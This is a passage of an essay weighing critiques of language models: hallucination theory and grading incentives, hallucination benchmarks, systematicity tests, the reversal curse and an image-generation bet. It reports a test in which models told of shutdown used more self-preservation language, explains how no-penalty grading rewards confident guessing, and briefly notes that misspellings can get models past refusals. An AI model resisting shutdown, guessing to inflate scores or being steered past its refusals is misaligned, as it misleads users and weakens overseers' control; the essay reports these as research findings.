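| A life in time | Events in an absurd order | A man puts on his coat, picks up the vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera |
| Mood | A sudden change of tone | A woman alone in the dark wonders about the gas bill and decides to watch a comedy |
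| A practical sense of what things are for | Absurd use of objects | A man without an umbrella takes sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain |
| An encounter with the things themselves | Invented facts | Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950 |

These are real predictions, but the examples are weak evidence for them. Only the last is a hallucination in the usual sense, and one may not be an error at all, since a woman alone in the dark may well think about the gas bill. Ackermann and Emanuilov give one output for each category and no comparison with questions outside these categories, so they cannot show that errors cluster where they expect. The Curie example is the most interesting, because Curie, who died in 1934, is so famous that a shortage of text can hardly explain the mistake. However, one answer doesn't show how often GPT-4 got her wrong.

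Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested a different question by telling each of twelve models that it was about to be shut down, ten times under each of three conditions. Ten of the models used more language of self-preservation when a fictional history of reasoning came before the message. Most used less when the message began with a reminder that they had no self. Ackermann and Emanuilov interpret this as an imitation of human concern, which is plausible, but anyone who thinks that models continue the text they are given would expect the same result.

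The weakest step in Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is the claim that a transformer has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain". A transformer has to produce some output, but that output can be "I don't know". They themselves propose training that rewards models for abstaining.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations without mentioning mood, care or grounding. They start by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that reliably wrote only true statements would in effect have judged each one. Leaving out some small corrections, they proved that

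rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistaken judgements.

Judging whether an answer is correct is easy when there is a pattern to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text does not give someone's birthday, a model cannot work it out from the rest of the text.

The researchers estimate how often this happens by counting facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a collection of text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next birthday stated will belong to someone whose birthday is not in the collection is about 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%. A model that has learned to continue text as its sources do will usually give a date for this person too, and the date will nearly always be wrong, because only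 one of the 365 possible dates is right.

For birthdays, the exact theorem is that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. With s = 20%, a billion examples and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least about 19%. With only 1,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

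This explanation is more specific than the claim that models lack a world, because it predicts which facts a model will get wrong. It fits the difference between a model's answers about Einstein and its answers about an obscure person. It also fits DeepSeek-V3's answers when the researchers asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

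Some errors have other causes. The same model repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### What a guess is worth

Companies train their models further after this stage, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist because of how researchers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses when unsure.

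Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k.

Without a penalty, k is 0 and the expected score is p, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. With a penalty, guessing is better than abstaining only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). The table gives the expected score of a guess.

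| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random date) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 right and scores 64, so it looks better. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the second model would lose 36 points and score 28.

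Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions for every test to state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a threshold t, they set the penalty for a wrong answer at t ÷ (1 − t), so that guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, although the paper misprints it as 2. They base this part of their explanation on an argument about incentives and did not test the effect of changing the grading. Companies may also train models to answer because users tend to prefer an answer to none.

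### Is hallucination inevitable?

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier form of the theorem about rare facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose title sounds like an in-principle argument. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A model that has only learned to predict text is roughly calibrated, because if its probabilities were consistently too high or too low, adjusting them would improve its predictions. Such a model must hallucinate about as often as the theorem requires.

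However, the theorem does not apply to every language model. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have not had further training. Further training can make a model less calibrated, and then the theorem no longer guarantees errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple system that never hallucinates, which uses a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Searching the web can also supply missing facts, but grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

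The 2023 version also defines hallucination without any notion of truth beyond the source of the training text, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct proof of a new theorem. The 2025 version avoids this problem by letting researchers count only false statements as errors.

### From 4% to 59%

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. When introducing the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Kalai and colleagues did, that grading without penalties encourages models to attempt every question. All but three of the models it initially tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

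Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly, and measures how often it guesses wrongly on them. The table takes the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the figures for the other three models from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

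| Model, autumn 2026 | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 59% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | About 65%, calculated from the other two figures | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Argon by about 17 points on right answers but by only 2 on the net score, because Opus also gave many more wrong answers. This is the same effect as in the example of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra also gave many right answers, and only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more.

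Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a rate of 4.2% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in its launch post and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis put it at about 50%. The denominator alone makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5's wrong answers were about 17% of all the questions, but half of the questions it did not get right.

All four systems in the table are language models, and none of them has a body or a life in which anything is at stake. An argument based on the nature of language models gives the same prediction for all four, so it cannot explain why one has a rate nearly fifteen times another's. The rate has also changed quickly within one company. On the original questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence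 Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points for the next version, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives 15% for Argon on the same questions. On the revised questions, OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Defenders can answer that the nature of the models explains why they hallucinate at all, while training determines how often. A rate of 4% is consistent with that, since some hallucination remains. But people also bluff in exams and misremember dates, so almost everyone would expect some invented answers from any system that has to answer hard questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov can add that short factual questions do not test for lapses of mood or a poor sense of time. That is true, but their own list also includes invented facts, which they attributed to the machine's inability to abstain.

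The stochastic parrots argument does poorly on the timing and specificity tests. It does better on the reason test, because learning to predict text does not in itself reward truth. But it fails the rival test, because Kalai and colleagues make the same point without any claim about meaning. The Heideggerian account is more specific, but it came years after the failure appeared. Neither does well on the persistence test, since the rate of invented facts fell sharply in Google's models without anyone giving them a stake in the world. The companies do not publish enough about their training to show whether new incentives caused the fall.

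A low rate does not show that a model's words are grounded, either, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Argon's 4% is more impressive because it also answered 48% of the questions correctly and only about 2% wrongly. It must have some way to tell apart the facts it can supply and the facts it cannot. But a model could do this by tracking how often and how consistently its training text repeats a fact, with no other connection to the person whose birthday it declines to give.

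## A rival argument: can neural networks combine concepts?

Most of the critics so far doubted that rules and symbols could amount to a mind, but Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought every mind needed them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they made an in-principle argument against neural networks, which were becoming popular again under the name "connectionism". They remarked that connectionism "gives solace" to people like the Dreyfus brothers. Their argument is worth comparing with Dreyfus's because it comes from the opposite side and concerns the kind of machine that later succeeded.

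### John loves the girl

Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it, and may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

They explained the difference by the way speakers build sentences out of parts. Someone who has the words "John", "loves" and "the girl", and a rule for combining them, can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They argued that thoughts must have parts too, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think the reverse. A symbolic program works like this by design, so if it can store loves(John, girl), it can also store loves(girl, John).

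In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, a unit or a pattern of units stood for a whole thought, and a network could have one such unit without having any other. A network might infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence about John and three other people, but not from one about John and two others. If minds were like this, they wrote, gaps "should proliferate arbitrarily". People's minds do not have such gaps, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network.

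Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about psychology, and it is narrower than it sounds. They accepted that a brain made of networks might run a symbol system, much as a computer made of transistors does, but denied that a network by itself explains why all minds are systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences. A machine could store all four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three.

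Strictly, then, a network that behaves well does not refute the argument. The argument predicts errors only if networks not designed to be systematic tend to have gaps, as the phrase "proliferate arbitrarily" suggests they do.

### Roles and fillers

Connectionists answered that networks can represent structure. Paul Smolensky proposed giving each person and each role a list of numbers. Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the lover is (1, 0) and the loved one is (0, 1). He then multiplied each of a person's numbers by each of their role's numbers to get a grid, and added the two people's grids to represent the whole thought, "John loves Mary".

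| "John loves Mary" | Lover | Loved |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 |

The "Lover" column is (1, 0), which represents John. The same procedure represents "Mary loves John" with the columns swapped, so a network that can represent either thought can represent both.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had been building structured representations for years, so structured representations could not be what divided the two camps. But *Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma for such models. A network that does not explain systematicity fails as a theory of thought, and one that explains it by running a symbol system is not an alternative to a symbol system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the networks offered as answers met the challenge.

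### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into SCAN, a test for the neural networks of the time. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left and then jump. A person who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" will understand "jump twice" without having heard it before.

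Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, the type that then dominated machine translation. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Networks did far worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on all kinds of commands with "walk", "run" and "look", but only on "jump" by itself, the best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right. On commands that needed more actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

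The networks did much better on "turn left", scoring 90.3%, although they had again seen that command only by itself. Turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands, so they had practised the action in other contexts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument gives no reason to expect this difference, but it would be expected from a learner that relies on what usually occurs together. Even so, a network that did well on "turn left" had exactly the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn described, carrying out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but getting "jump right and turn left" wrong.

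More examples narrowed the gap for "jump". With eight different combinations in the training data, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes this way of generalising as "fuzzy" and based on similarity, as Fodor and Marcus had suspected.

### Practice in invented languages

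In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) largely overcame the failure with a small but otherwise standard transformer. With ordinary training, the same transformer still got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, so its design was not the reason for the improvement.

They changed the training instead. The network practised on 100,000 sets of questions, each about a newly invented language in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. In the language they kept for testing, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. Putting "kiki" between two words reverses their order, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. Each set came with a few examples. Because the words meant something different in the next language, the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to learn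 to work out meanings from the examples.

Twenty-five people learned the test language from 14 examples and answered 80.7% of new questions correctly. The best network answered 82.4% correctly, or 100% when it always chose its most likely answer. On SCAN, where the researchers shuffled the meanings of the words in a similar way, the error rate for "jump" fell to 0.22%, but the network still got all the longer sequences wrong.

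The 2023 paper presents this as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the best network with 100 other questions in the test language, matching words to colours in every possible way. It answered 51 of them correctly every time, 24 some of the time and 25 never. On one question its accuracy was 76% when the new colour was red and 41% when it was yellow. It could learn a word that meant "repeat this eight times" but not one that meant "nine times" or "once", because its training covered only two to eight repetitions.

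The score of 51 is hard to interpret because nobody gave people the same 100 questions, and people had got almost a fifth of the original questions wrong. The repetitions are more informative, since it is hard to imagine a person who can repeat something eight times but not once.

The network in these studies has about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains in large models. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues say the gap is "smaller than ever before". They note that language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training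 text. But they report that a misspelling or a change of capital letters can make a model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with systematic representations, whereas most tests measure behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues have the better case on behaviour. A model full of arbitrary gaps could hardly have helped Levent Alpöge find his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

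Symbols still help programs learn from fewer examples. According to *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, a hybrid program that learns explicit rules for combining words mastered all of SCAN from 14 examples, compared with nearly 17,000 for an ordinary network. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims about the advantages of structure. But SCAN has only 13 words and no exceptions, and Cyc's history shows how much harder it is to apply explicit rules to ordinary language.

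### Facts learned in one direction

Large language models can fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it, which looks even more like the phrase book. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. When the facts put the description first, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions in that order, such as "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", but only 0.1% of questions that gave the name and asked for the description. When the facts put the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

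A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This comparison is weaker, because many people who know the first fact would also struggle with the second question.

Word order in the training text explains the failure well. When a text mentions A and then B, learning to predict the next word makes B more probable after A, but does not make A more probable after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained in one direction gives the correct reverse answer no advantage over wrong ones. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the problem to word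 order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, since training on both orders largely removes it.

This failure only partly fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They worried that a network might be able to represent one sentence and not its counterpart. But GPT-4 can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so it can represent both. It has trouble retrieving the fact from memory.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models with ordinary next-word training still show the curse, scoring near 0% on reversed questions. Models trained to fill in hidden words did better. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT, an older model, scored 86.4% with one such method, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 45.0% with another. Both scored zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

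Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked at the models' internal activity. The patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not identify the connection between them. The models seemed to have stored the two as separate entries, as in a phrase book. All the models tested were small. The largest models were presumably trained on most well-known facts in both orders, so ordinary users may seldom notice the problem.

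### A bet about five pictures

Image generators made similar errors. When asked in June 2022 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the best generators tended to draw the right parts but put the lipstick on the astronaut, which is a more usual combination than lipstick on a fox.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* tells how Scott Alexander predicted that slightly better models would soon fix most of these mistakes. A reader called Vitor replied that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and offered to bet. They agreed on five scenes:

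- a stained glass picture of a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder that is holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

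Alexander would win $100 if the best generator on 1 June 2025 got at least three scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each scene. Gwern would settle any dispute.

| Date | Generator | Scenes right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Staff of Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
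| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

In September 2022, Alexander had counted three successes and announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. His readers objected, Surge's staff sided with them, and he agreed to wait.

The bet's terms were generous. A generator that gets a scene right 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and would win the bet about 99% of the time. But ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which such a generator would do only about once in 3,000 times.

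In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image generators had mastered composition. He argued that companies could have trained on the five prompts, which had been public for three years. In less than an hour he found half a dozen new prompts that ChatGPT 4o got wrong. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and the model failed four times in a row.

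Marcus is right that five prompts cannot establish a general ability. Memorised prompts are a less likely explanation for the successes, since Marcus reports that the model also correctly drew a scientist standing in a nightclub and holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. Several of the failures he found involve an unusual number of parts. Models also miscount extra legs in pictures because they default to the normal number, and the same bias may explain these failures, rather than difficulty combining concepts.

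Alexander admitted that ChatGPT 4o failed on a longer prompt of his own, with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. Marcus predicted that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but the two men have not agreed on what "easy" means.

### Which critique did better?

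Dreyfus passes the timing test, and so do Fodor and Pylyshyn. Dreyfus was more specific about tasks, naming chess, go and translation in his table. Fodor and Pylyshyn were more specific about the form of the error, and Lake and Baroni could turn their description almost directly into an experiment. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory was that gaps appear "arbitrarily", so they could not predict where the gaps would be, and they did not predict that "jump" would fail and "turn left" would mostly succeed.

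Fodor and Pylyshyn chose a better target than Dreyfus by criticising neural networks. His 1965 argument lost much of its force when AI abandoned written rules, although he and his brother later criticised networks too. But Fodor and Pylyshyn did not foresee the transformer, which can use what it finds at one word to look up another. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to how an ordinary computer finds things in its memory.

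The failures predicted in the 1988 paper did not last much longer than those Dreyfus predicted. Standard networks learned to handle "jump twice" 35 years after the 1988 paper. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 32 years after Dreyfus's paper, and a comparable win at Go came 51 years after it. The mistakes in the five pictures lasted only three years from the start of the bet. The reversal curse persists under ordinary training, and some of the failures to judge relevance that Dreyfus described also persist.

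The success with "jump" counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn on the persistence test, because it came from training the same kind of network differently. Their argument also does poorly on the rival test. Lake and Baroni acknowledged in 2017 that their results could be seen as confirming a basic principle of statistics, that a learner does best when the test resembles the training. That principle also explains the reversal curse, although Berglund and colleagues called their result surprising.

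Both sides left themselves a way to avoid refutation. Dreyfus made an exception for other kinds of computer, and Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that any network that succeeds must be running a symbol system. Researchers can at least test that second claim, because a symbol system should apply a rule in the same way to every case the rule covers. The network that could repeat a circle eight times but not nine failed this test, though it had matched people on the original questions.
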